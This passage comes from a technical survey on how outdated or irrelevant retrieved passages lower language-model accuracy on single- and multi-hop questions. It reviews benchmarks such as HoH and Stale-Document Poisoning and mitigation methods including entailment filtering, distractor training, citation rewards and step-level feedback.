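| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 → 66.9 | 4.9 → 18.7 | 84.5 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 → 54.5 | 4.1 → 19.9 | 73.1 → 34.6 |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the loss as a drop of at least 20%. In these rows, the score fell by 22 to 39 points. Accuracy fell by less, about 12 points for the largest model and 23 for the other two, because a right answer that turns wrong lowers the score by two points. Ordinary distractors did far less damage. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by less than one point.

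The order of the passages strongly affected scores, even though each passage carried a date. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9 when the newer one came first and 61.0 when it came second. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newer passage second, scoring 61.5 compared with 7.8 when it came first. When five distractors were added and the newest passage came first, Qwen's score fell to −2.8, below the zero a model would get for answering every question with "I don't know".

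An outdated passage on its own was worse than no relevant passage. The models mostly said they were unsure when the search found neither the current nor the outdated passage, but they often gave the old answer with confidence when it found only the outdated one. This is the fourth kind of harm defined earlier, the loss of abstentions. HoH provides little evidence about harmful flips, because its facts changed in 2024 and Llama 3.1's training data reportedly end in December 2023, so the model could hardly have known the new answers closed-book.

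Models sometimes answered incorrectly even when they could recognize the outdated passage. Ouyang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each passage was current. Llama 3.1 70B answered 4% of questions incorrectly when it judged both passages correctly, and 36% when it recognized the outdated passage but didn't recognize the current one as current.

All the outdated passages in HoH are earlier versions of the same articles, so they look almost identical to the current ones. Outdated pages on the web come from many sources and vary much more. This might make them easier to tell from current pages, or it might make an old claim look widely supported.

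### Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison using FactConsolidation, a memory test for AI agents. The test gives a model a long list of numbered statements, some of which contradict earlier ones. The prompt includes the rule that the higher number marks the newer fact. For example, if an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, Kyd counts as the right answer.

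For each of 74 single-hop questions, the researchers gave each model four statements. One version had the newest fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete fact. This replacement lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

Retrieving more text made the problem worse. With BM25 and a budget of 64 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 of 100 questions correctly. With 512 tokens it answered 32 correctly, although the retrieved text always included the newest statement. On questions for which an outdated, conflicting statement existed, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%.

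The "new" facts in this test are invented, and the obsolete ones are often true in the real world. A model that answers Beaumarchais may therefore be relying on its own memory as much as on the old statement. The experiment shows that an obsolete statement can do much more harm than an unrelated one, but the size of the effect may differ when the model's memory supports the newer fact or neither fact.

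### Stale-Document Poisoning

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured harmful flips directly in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 reversals, which are changes in official guidance or rules that made a once-correct answer wrong. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platforms' policies. One legal example is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the doctrine that US courts should defer to federal agencies' reading of ambiguous laws.

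The model first answered each question closed-book. For each question it got right, it then answered again with one outdated document in the prompt. The rate at which retrieval overturns correct answers, h, is the share of these questions that the model no longer answered correctly.

On the medical questions, a plainly labeled document with no instruction overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Labeling the document "most current" made Qwen much more likely to follow it without the instruction, but had almost no further effect with it.

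The next table gives the rates for all four fields, with the instruction and the "most current" label.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were no safer overall. GPT-5.5 could give the current answers to nearly all the questions, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, presumably under the same instruction. Outdated documents overturned a smaller share of its correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small.

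Six open models corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong medical answers and kept all their right ones when given a current document instead of an outdated one. However, they used outdated documents almost as readily as current ones.

These counts give a rough estimate of the share of outdated documents above which retrieval lowers accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, current documents corrected 32 answers and outdated ones made 37 correct answers wrong. If a share s of the documents is outdated, gains and losses balance when 32(1 − s) = 37s, or at about 46%. If the GPT-5.5 test used all 87 medical questions, current documents could correct at most four answers and outdated ones would make 74 wrong, so retrieval would lower accuracy once more than about 5% of the documents were outdated. Both estimates assume that the model receives one document per question and is instructed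 to follow it.

### Changing only the date

An outdated document and a current one recommend different things, so the comparison above changes both content and validity. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals with a known end date and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, keeping the document, the question and the two answer options the same. The document was valid on one date and outdated on the other.

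The score was the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. Two further versions of the prompt included when the old guidance stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
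|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Once the prompt stated the end date, the two large models switched almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use validity information but don't infer it from ordinary dates.

The models score low with dates alone partly because they lack information. The dates of a 2012 document and a 2025 question don't show whether the guidance changed in between, since plenty of guidance from 2012 still applies. The model would have to recall the change and when it happened. With the end date in the prompt, it only has to compare two dates. A search system therefore can't rely on a publication date to replace an end date, even with a capable model.

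The researchers also used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one run into another, to study how the date affects the answer inside the two large models. They tested each model on up to 20 questions where it had correctly switched answers. Copying the state at the answering date from the "still valid" run into the "outdated" run moved the model's preference back to the old answer. In Qwen2.5-72B, the preference shifted by 23.08 logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible words), compared with 23.07 when they changed the date itself. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, shifted it by only 0.04.

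That first result is not very surprising, because the swap closely resembles editing the prompt. It took place at the very bottom of the network, where the state is still little more than the words of the date. The layers where the date reaches the final decision are more informative. These were mainly layers 31 to 39 in Llama 3.1 70B and layers 55 to 63 in Qwen2.5-72B. In both models, the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, carried the effect first. The same parts of the network also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so they are probably not specific to judging whether a document is out of date.

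In a separate test on smaller models, the researchers took questions where an outdated document had turned the model away from the current answer. They then patched the model, replacing its internal state at the last word of the prompt with the state from a run without the document. Patching restored the preference for the current answer in only 1 of 39 cases for Qwen and 2 of 37 for Llama.

### Ranking newer documents higher

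Ahmed and colleagues then tried to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. Their re-ranker took the four documents most similar to the question and scored each of them by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of wrong answers with plain dense retrieval and with the re-ranker.

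| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the gain was 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four differences are statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with counts over all 100 law and 87 medical questions, so they seem to include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, not just those where its answer changed from right to wrong.

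More than half the answers were still wrong after re-ranking. One reason may be how the formula measures recency. If the collection spans 40 years, a document that is four years newer gains only 0.05 points, which a small difference in similarity can cancel. In an earlier and simpler test, a rule that relied on correct dates cut harmful flips from 16 of 66 to zero for GPT-4o. But any such rule depends on the dates, and when the researchers supplied wrong ones, the re-ranker never put the current document first.

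### How much one supplied document resembles a search

In the main Stale-Document Poisoning test, the only evidence in the prompt is a single sentence made from a template, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015" followed by a recommendation. A real search returns several results, often including the current guidance. A web page also contains details that may reveal its age, such as old product names or a notice that a newer version exists.

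The 30% and 37% rates also apply only when a model receives an outdated document and nothing else, on questions that the researchers chose because the answer had changed. If a model received only outdated text for 5% of the questions it can answer, a flip rate of 30% would make it lose 1.5% of its right answers. None of these studies measured how often ordinary searches return only outdated text.

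The HoH results are closer to a search because the current and outdated passages appear together, and the harm was still large for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, Walters and colleagues found outdated answers in only 1% to 6% of cases when newer models received ten search results that included the current page. The single-document test therefore seems to give roughly an upper limit on the harm when the search also finds the current page. That test may be quite realistic for a narrow collection, such as a hospital's own guidelines, where one old file may be the only match.

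### Outdated links in a chain

Answers to questions with more hops are more likely to rely on an outdated passage. If each hop independently has probability s of relying on one, a k-hop chain has probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ of doing so at least once. When s is 10%, that is about 27% for a three-hop chain.

| Chance per hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
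| 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% |

The 10% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. Not every chain with an outdated passage will end in a wrong answer, either. Qwen2.5-7B accepted outdated passages 37% of the time without instructions and 75% of the time with them. At the lower rate, about 11% of three-hop chains would go wrong for this reason, and at the higher rate, about 21% would.

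The independence assumption is doubtful too. Most chains have only one or two links that can become outdated, because directors and prime ministers change but birthplaces don't. If only one link in a three-hop chain can be outdated, and it has a 30% chance of being so, the average per hop is still 10%, but 30% of such chains contain an outdated passage. If a system searches an old copy of Wikipedia, outdated passages will tend to occur in the same chains, so fewer chains will be affected for the same average.

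An outdated passage at the first hop misdirects the search just as the misread passage about Henrik Dahl did. A system asked where the director of the Varnholt Opera House was born may read an old page that names Ingrid Holm as director, then find a correct biography that says she was born in Bergen. Because a birthplace doesn't change, checking whether the biography is current won't reveal the error.

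A chain that mixes old and current pages can produce an answer that was never right. Suppose an orchestra moved from Lund to Malmö in 2022, and Lund elected a new mayor in 2023. Asked for the mayor of the orchestra's home city, a system reads an old page that names Lund and then looks up Lund's current mayor. That person was never mayor of Lund while the orchestra was based there. If both pages had dated from before the move, the answer would have been right at one time. Choosing the newest page at each hop separately doesn't prevent this, because the second search correctly finds Lund's current mayor. The system has to identify the right city in the first hop.

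### The evidence on multi-hop questions

The four main benchmarks can't measure how outdated passages affect multi-hop question answering, because they don't label which passages are out of date and some of their own reference answers are outdated. Most of the evidence comes from studies of memory, in which a model reads old and new facts together without searching between hops.

In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) studied systems that save a model's processed reading of a text and reuse it for later questions. The saved text can go out of date, so Shepard tested whether a model would use a correction supplied next to it. Each text was about 6,000 tokens long, described invented people and projects, and contained one outdated fact. Llama 3.1 8B had to combine two facts to answer each question, and Shepard kept only questions the model could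 answer from a fully corrected text.

The model answered about 34% of these two-hop questions correctly when given the old text and a single correction. Accuracy was almost the same whether the old text came from the saved memory or the model read it afresh, so the result probably also applies to an ordinary prompt containing an outdated passage and its replacement. When 511 updates about other facts accompanied the correction, accuracy fell to 9%, or to 24% if a retriever selected the most relevant updates. Adding the same amount of text without any updates reduced accuracy much less.

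Single-hop questions were easier. With the best way of presenting the updates, the model answered about 63% of these questions correctly when given one update and 80% when given 32. The single-hop and multi-hop groups contain different questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the second hop, but it is in the expected direction.

The wording of the correction had a surprisingly large effect. When the correction repeated the question it answered, the model used it 93% of the time, but it also used false corrections in that form 88% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from removing a hop, since the model doesn't have to combine facts when one sentence gives both the full question and its answer. These figures all come from one small model. A brief check on a second model showed an effect in the same direction, with higher rates.

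FactConsolidation also has multi-hop questions, which at first seem to give much stronger evidence. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that the best system answered 78% of single-hop questions but only 28% of multi-hop ones on the longest list of facts. By the count in *MoM* (2026), later statements overwrite 55% to 63% of the facts, depending on the list, far more than in the 10% example.

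Part of that gap comes from errors in the test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program that always uses the newest statement, as the instructions require. They found that this rule can't reach the reference answer for 67 of 800 questions, 60 of them multi-hop. One is about the capital of the country where a footballer's sport began. The list gives that country as India and later changes India's capital from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the reference answer is still New Delhi. On the longest list, about a third of the multi-hop questions have this problem, so a system that handles outdated facts perfectly is marked wrong on them.

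The length of the list explains more of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 80% of the multi-hop questions correctly with a list of 6,000 tokens and 14% with 32,000. Even on the multi-hop questions that Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 74% right overall but only 4 of 36 with the longest list. Systems that search the list have the usual trouble finding a second fact when the query doesn't name it. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), which tested six memory systems, attributes their low multi-hop scores to this kind of chaining and argues that handling replaced facts perfectly would not fix them.

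*MemTxn* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether outdated facts lower scores. It kept the prompt the same and changed only whether the model could see the replaced versions of each fact. Hiding them raised scores for all six models on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. The gain was smaller on multi-hop questions, perhaps because the model still has to find and connect the new facts.

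Hiding old facts can also hurt multi-hop question answering. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a system that deleted replaced facts at first did worse on multi-hop questions because it grouped facts about different relations together, kept only the newest and deleted facts that another hop needed. GPT-4o-mini had correctly separated the two groups of facts in only 34 of 100 questions.

Newer benchmarks for search agents are closer to the real situation. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds multi-hop questions from facts that are new or have changed between two snapshots of Wikidata. The instructions for *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) require chains of at least five hops that end in a recent fact. Earlier hops may also use recent facts, and an outdated passage there could send the search in the wrong direction, but the instructions don't require them. Both benchmarks can show whether agents find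 new information. But to measure the harm from an outdated link, an experimenter would have to run the same question with the old and the new passage at a chosen hop and let the agent search onward from each.

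## Methods that reduce the harm

Researchers have tried to reduce the harm from search by choosing which passages the answering model sees, training the model to ignore misleading ones, and checking each step of a search. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested a filter and a training method on Llama 2 13B in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, and much of the later work resembles one or the other.

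### When Google results help and when they hurt

Yoran and colleagues had the model break each question into follow-up questions, in the style of Self-Ask. The model received one passage for the original question and one for each follow-up, all from Google searches directed at English Wikipedia. In further tests, they replaced the top result with either the lowest-ranked one Google returned (ninth on average) or a random passage (the top result for a different question).

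The table shows F1 for 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, and exact match for Natural Questions and StrategyQA. Answers to Fermi questions are rough estimates, scored by how close they are to the right order of magnitude.

| Dataset | No search | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
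| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 13.8 |

The top search result raised the score by 21 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 15 on Bamboogle, but lowered it by 6 on StrategyQA and 2 on Fermi. Random passages lowered the score on all five datasets. StrategyQA and Fermi questions don't state what to look up. Examples include whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros and how many high fives LeBron James has given or received. Hardly any passages answer such questions directly, so even the best search result may act mostly as a distractor.

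Yoran and colleagues also read 240 answers that had apparently gone from right to wrong because of a low-ranked or random passage. The passage had caused an error in 73% of them. In the rest, either the new answer was also acceptable or the closed-book answer had been right only by luck. On 2WikiMultihopQA, low-ranked passages mostly made the model answer a follow-up question wrongly, while random passages mostly made it ask the wrong follow-up. With random passages, the model also failed to reach an answer within five steps on 37% of these questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop.

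The effect of retrieved passages depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. Random passages cut the score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 32.0 to 13.7 when each example included the top Google result, but only to 27.0 when the examples had no passages. The examples without passages also did better when the model received top results (56.0 against 51.6). Yoran and colleagues suggest that examples with retrieved passages teach the model to rely on whatever it receives. Changing the examples is easy, so it is worth trying before any of the methods below.

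### Filtering passages by entailment

A text entails a statement if the statement follows from it. Yoran and colleagues used a small entailment model, with 407 million parameters, to decide whether to trust an answer based on search:

1. Llama answers the question twice, once from memory and once with the retrieved passages.
2. The entailment model estimates the probability that the passages entail the second answer. It does the same for the answer to each follow-up question.
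3. If every probability is at least 0.5, the system returns the answer based on search. Otherwise it falls back to the closed-book answer.

In one example, Llama correctly answered who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* without retrieval. It got the question wrong when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a different character, Cooper Barrett. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the filter should reject an answer based on it.

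The filter removed nearly all of the harm. With random passages, the scores on all five datasets were within 0.2 points of the closed-book scores. With top results, the StrategyQA score rose to 66.2, slightly above its closed-book score. But the filter also removed much of the benefit of search. With top results, it lowered the score from 53.1 to 39.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 62.7 to 55.2 on Bamboogle, which erased about two thirds of the gain from search on 2WikiMultihopQA and half on Bamboogle.

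The main reason is that the filter rejected many useful passages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the entailment probability was below one third for 83% of the questions, yet search raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the probability was low but search had led to the right answer. In about half of them, the entailment model was wrong. In many of the others, the passages didn't entail the answer by themselves, perhaps because Llama had supplied a missing fact from memory. Long chains make wrongful rejections more likely, since one rejected step discards the whole answer.

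Entailment also doesn't guarantee truth. The filter could catch the misreading in the earlier opera house example, because a passage about Henrik Dahl's roof trusses doesn't entail that he was the architect. But an old page that names Ingrid Holm as the director does entail that she directs the opera house, so the filter would accept the outdated answer. The method needs no training, but the model has to answer every question twice.

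### Scoring passages by their usefulness

A system can choose better passages before the reader sees them, instead of checking an answer afterwards. This is difficult because a passage's usefulness may depend on another passage, as with the article on Mack Rides.

Jain and Garimella trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, to score passages by how much they contribute to answering a question. OpenAI's o1 first answered each training question and noted which passages supported each step of its reasoning. GPT-4o then read that reasoning and rated every passage from 1 (not used) to 5 (essential). RoBERTa-large learned to predict these ratings from about 5,000 examples.

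The scorer placed 98% of the gold passages in the top five on HotpotQA, 99% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 73% on MuSiQue. The next table shows a reader's exact-match accuracy with the passages each method chose. MDR is a retriever designed for multi-hop questions, used here with its own reranker.

| Passages ranked by | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 54.4 | 32.3 | 39.5 |
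| MDR | 73.6 | 70.3 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Usefulness scorer | 87.1 | 79.4 | 68.5 |

The scorer reads only the question and one passage at a time, so it can't check whether the article on Mack Rides follows from the one on Lost Gravity. Jain and Garimella argue that the ratings already contain this information, and they found that larger Llama models did worse even when given all the passages together.

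Another possibility is that the scorer learned what gold passages look like. Trivedi and colleagues showed that a model can use clues in the passages to identify the gold ones in 2WikiMultihopQA without reading the question, and the scorer has its largest lead on that dataset. On MuSiQue, which has fewer such clues, GPT-4o's ranking led to slightly more correct answers than the scorer's.

The test also used only the 10 or 20 passages that come with each question. Picking the right manufacturer out of all of Wikipedia would be much harder. The scorer takes little compute to run and trains on a single GPU, but producing the ratings requires two commercial models.

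Other ways to control what the model reads include searching again only at flagged hops, ranking newer documents higher and limiting the number of searches.

### Training on good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues' second method was to train Llama on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. They had GPT-3 write step-by-step solutions to multi-hop questions without retrieval, and discarded solutions that failed an automatic check. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, a solution had to contain the correct intermediate answers. They then added a passage to each step, choosing the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability. Llama learned to produce the correct next step whichever passage it received.

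The table compares this with training on the same solutions without passages or with top results only. The scores are F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The researchers tested only the first two versions closed-book.

| Llama 2 13B | No search | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Trained without passages | 42.2 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
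| Trained with top results | – | 66.7 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| Trained with mixed passages | – | 66.9 | 45.0 | 41.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to solve this kind of question, since the model trained without passages improved nearly as much. Training on mixed passages raised scores with random passages by about 4 points over training on top results alone, and didn't lower scores when retrieval was good. On StrategyQA, search no longer hurt but didn't help either, since the model trained on mixed passages scored 70.1 with the top result and the one trained without passages scored 69.8 closed-book.

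Bamboogle was too small to train on, so Yoran and colleagues used it to test whether the benefits of training carried over to a new benchmark. A model trained on the other two multi-hop datasets scored 64.7 with top results and 43.6 with random passages. The untrained model, with no passages in its worked examples, scored 68.0 and 39.5. Training therefore helped with random passages but not with top results, though the differences are only four or five questions out of about 120. With random passages, both models scored below the untrained model's closed-book score of 47.4.

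This training is cheap. It used 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and took at most 3.5 hours on one GPU.

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, repeated the idea with harder distractors. They took these from the top ten results of a dense retriever and trained five Llama 2 and Vicuna models on five datasets. Training only on gold passages taught the models to depend on the passage even when it was useless. When half the training passages were distractors, the models did almost as well with a distractor as with no passage on three of the datasets, and still used gold passages just as well. On MuSiQue, one of the two exceptions, scores improved but stayed below the closed-book level, perhaps because the models needed more data to learn to handle several passages.

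Shen and colleagues conclude that a separate relevance check is often unnecessary, because it adds delay and can make mistakes. Their MuSiQue result makes that conclusion less convincing for multi-hop questions.

### Rewarding the right evidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a reader for identifying the useful passages as well as for answering correctly. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to cite the passages it used. Its reward is

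reward = 5A + 5R − 2W + F

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R is the share of gold passages that the model cites, W is the number of wrong citations, and F rewards correct formatting. Suppose the model answers a two-hop question correctly and cites both gold passages and one distractor. It earns 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 points, plus F. Citing everything is a bad strategy, because the 18 distractors that come with a two-hop MuSiQue question would cost it 36 points.

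Huang and colleagues compared training with different numbers of distractors. In one version, every question came with its full set of distractors. In another, half the questions had at most one distractor and the rest had the full set. Each cell below gives F1 with only the gold passages, followed by F1 with the distractors added.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
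| None | 67.9 → 60.7 | 70.3 → 48.7 | 41.2 → 25.9 |
| Always the full set | 74.3 → 66.0 | 71.8 → 68.0 | 54.6 → 40.9 |
| Half with at most one distractor | 76.2 → 68.9 | 75.1 → 70.8 | 65.1 → 47.2 |

Training on half easy questions and half questions with the full set of distractors worked better than always using the full set, even when the test included every distractor. Huang and colleagues think the easy questions teach the model to cite passages more quickly. The even split also worked better than gradually increasing the number of distractors.

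The model improved at answering in general more than it learned to resist distractors. On HotpotQA, distractors lowered its score by about 7 points both before and after training. On MuSiQue, the drop grew from 15 points to 18, though it shrank from 37% to 27% of the score with gold passages alone. The drop nearly disappeared only on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it fell from 22 points to 4. The gold passages were always in the input, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do when a search misses them. Training used about 5,000 questions from each benchmark and eight H100 GPUs.

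Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, used a similar reward to train three reasoning models on general problems with added distractors, many of them written by a language model. An ordinary outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Their rationale-aware reward adds a bonus when the model copies or paraphrases the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning and a judge model finds that this text matches the reference. The next table gives each model's overall score on NoisyBench with hard distractors, and then its score on MuSiQue.

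| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 / 17.5 | 6.3 / 8.1 | 41.6 / 46.5 |
| Different prompt | 25.0 / 22.0 | 14.4 / 13.1 | 42.2 / 52.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 / 16.2 | 14.7 / 7.1 | 27.5 / 22.9 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 / 22.4 | 23.4 / 34.3 | 42.3 / 50.3 |
| Outcome and rationale rewards | 33.4 / 20.5 | 25.6 / 30.3 | 44.4 / 51.9 |

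The rationale-aware reward gave all three models their best overall score and raised Qwen3-4B's from 24.6 to 33.4, though the outcome reward alone raised it to 31.5. The overall gain does not guarantee better multi-hop answers. On MuSiQue, adding the rationale reward lowered the scores of the two smaller models, from 22.4 to 20.5 and from 34.3 to 30.3, and the largest model scored highest when only its prompt was changed. NoisyBench averages about 250 questions per dataset, so a two-point difference may be only about five questions.

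Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, lowered five of the six scores in the table that can be compared with the no-change baseline. The exception was DeepSeek's overall score. Lee and colleagues attribute the drops to forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already has. Yoran and colleagues and Shen and colleagues got good results from the same kind of training, but they used older models and mostly trained and tested on the same datasets. Adding distractors to the training data is evidently not enough by itself.

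### Generated distractors for search agents

A reader receives its passages, but a search agent also has to decide what to do after a bad result. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAGShaper*, generated training data for this. Their system uses gpt-oss-120b to explore Wikipedia from a starting topic, write a question that needs several of the facts it found, and create four kinds of distractors:

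- a near-double with the wrong date or version, such as a 2025 financial report for a question about 2024
- a false shortcut, which links two facts directly and skips the step between them
- a fragment that contains only part of the answer
- an opinion that contradicts the facts.

The same model then solves each question as a search agent. Two of the distractors appear in its first set of results, and more may appear later. Distractors never appear in two searches in a row, so that the agent has a chance to recover. Tao and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a nearly perfect answer and trained smaller models to imitate them.

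Their tests covered Bamboogle and three mainly single-hop datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA and AmbigQA. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B after training on 4,500 examples of each kind.

| Training data | Bamboogle, exact match | Bamboogle, F1 | Average, exact match | Average, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.4 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| RAGShaper without distractors | 38.4 | 58.9 | 33.8 | 51.6 |
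| RAGShaper with distractors | 58.5 | 70.3 | 48.8 | 59.8 |

Removing distractors from the training data lowered average exact match from 48.8 to 33.8. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that training on clean data is insufficient. But average F1 fell by only 8 points, so some of the 15-point loss in exact match probably comes from answers with extra or missing words.

Removing the distractors may also have changed the questions. The system chooses facts for a question partly by how many documents it has collected about them, including distractors. The version without distractors scored lower than a model trained on ordinary benchmark questions, which suggests its training data had other weaknesses. A cleaner test would keep the same questions and remove the distractors only from the search results.

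RAGShaper needs no human annotators, but a large model has to explore, write and solve every example. Some of the runs include more than 40 searches.

### Checking each step

An agent trained only on its final answer can earn a reward for a bad chain that happens to end well. *PRO-Step* trains an agent with feedback on each step as well. Its procedure has four parts:

1. Qwen2.5-7B makes 16 attempts at each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue.
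2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labels each step good or bad and gives a reason. A model with 8 billion parameters learns to do the same.
3. The agent explores several possible next steps for each of 5,000 questions, and the smaller judge scores them.
4. Training makes the agent more likely to take the better step in each pair.

To rank possible next steps, the system uses

value = average outcome + 0.3 × step score

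The step score is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The outcome is based on the F1 of the answers that follow, multiplied by 0.9 for each step taken, to discourage long searches. The step score can therefore determine which of two steps with similar outcomes ranks higher, but it rarely overrides a large difference in outcome. The training data also included only pairs in which the preferred step led to a clearly better final answer.

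In one published example, an agent searching for information about Vernon Sewell confuses him with John Sewell and gives a wrong answer at its second step. The judge marks the step as bad because it concerns the wrong person. The agent keeps trying other queries, finds the right evidence at step eight and answers correctly at step nine. After training, the agent runs without the judge, so it has to rely on what it learned from such corrections.

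The scores below are exact match, with three passages per search from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Method (7B model) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.7 | 24.6 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| One search | 31.6 | 28.3 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| Search-R1 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 13.0 | 33.6 |
| PRO-Step without step scores | 36.8 | 41.4 | 12.3 | 34.4 |
| PRO-Step | 38.7 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 36.8 |

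In this experiment, a single search with the BGE retriever improved the score on 2WikiMultihopQA, although it returned only three passages. The losses in the Search-R1 comparison may therefore be due more to its retriever, E5, than to the number of passages.

PRO-Step beat Search-R1 by 9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but PRO-Step had trained on questions from that benchmark and Search-R1 had not. It is fairer to compare PRO-Step with the version without step scores. The step scores added 1.9 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.4 on Bamboogle (a difference of three questions), but only 0.2 on MuSiQue.

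The step scores did make the reasoning behind correct answers more reliable. Among correct answers to a sample from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, the share with at least one bad intermediate step fell from 40.3% to 26.8%. But QwQ-32B labeled the steps in both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned which steps that model rates well. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with 91% of QwQ-32B's labels for answers and 77% for searches, but only 56% for pure reasoning steps.

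It is less clear that PRO-Step is especially good at recovering from errors. When the first search on 2WikiMultihopQA missed the gold passage and a later one found it, PRO-Step scored 52.8 and Search-R1 scored 47.4. But PRO-Step's lead was larger, at 12.1 points, when the first search succeeded. The two agents were also compared on different sets of questions.

Another weakness is that the labeling rules require QwQ-32B to judge claims by the retrieved documents rather than its own knowledge, and to mark an answer as bad if it contradicts those documents. QwQ-32B can therefore label a step as good when it follows an outdated page, or as bad when it correctly rejects the page using the agent's own knowledge. This training may help an agent avoid the wrong Sewell but could make harmful flips more likely when a passage is false or outdated.

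Most of the computation happens before the agent is used. The first stage alone produced about 110,000 steps for QwQ-32B to label, and the later exploration ran 64 rounds for each question. Once trained, the agent needs no extra model to answer a question.

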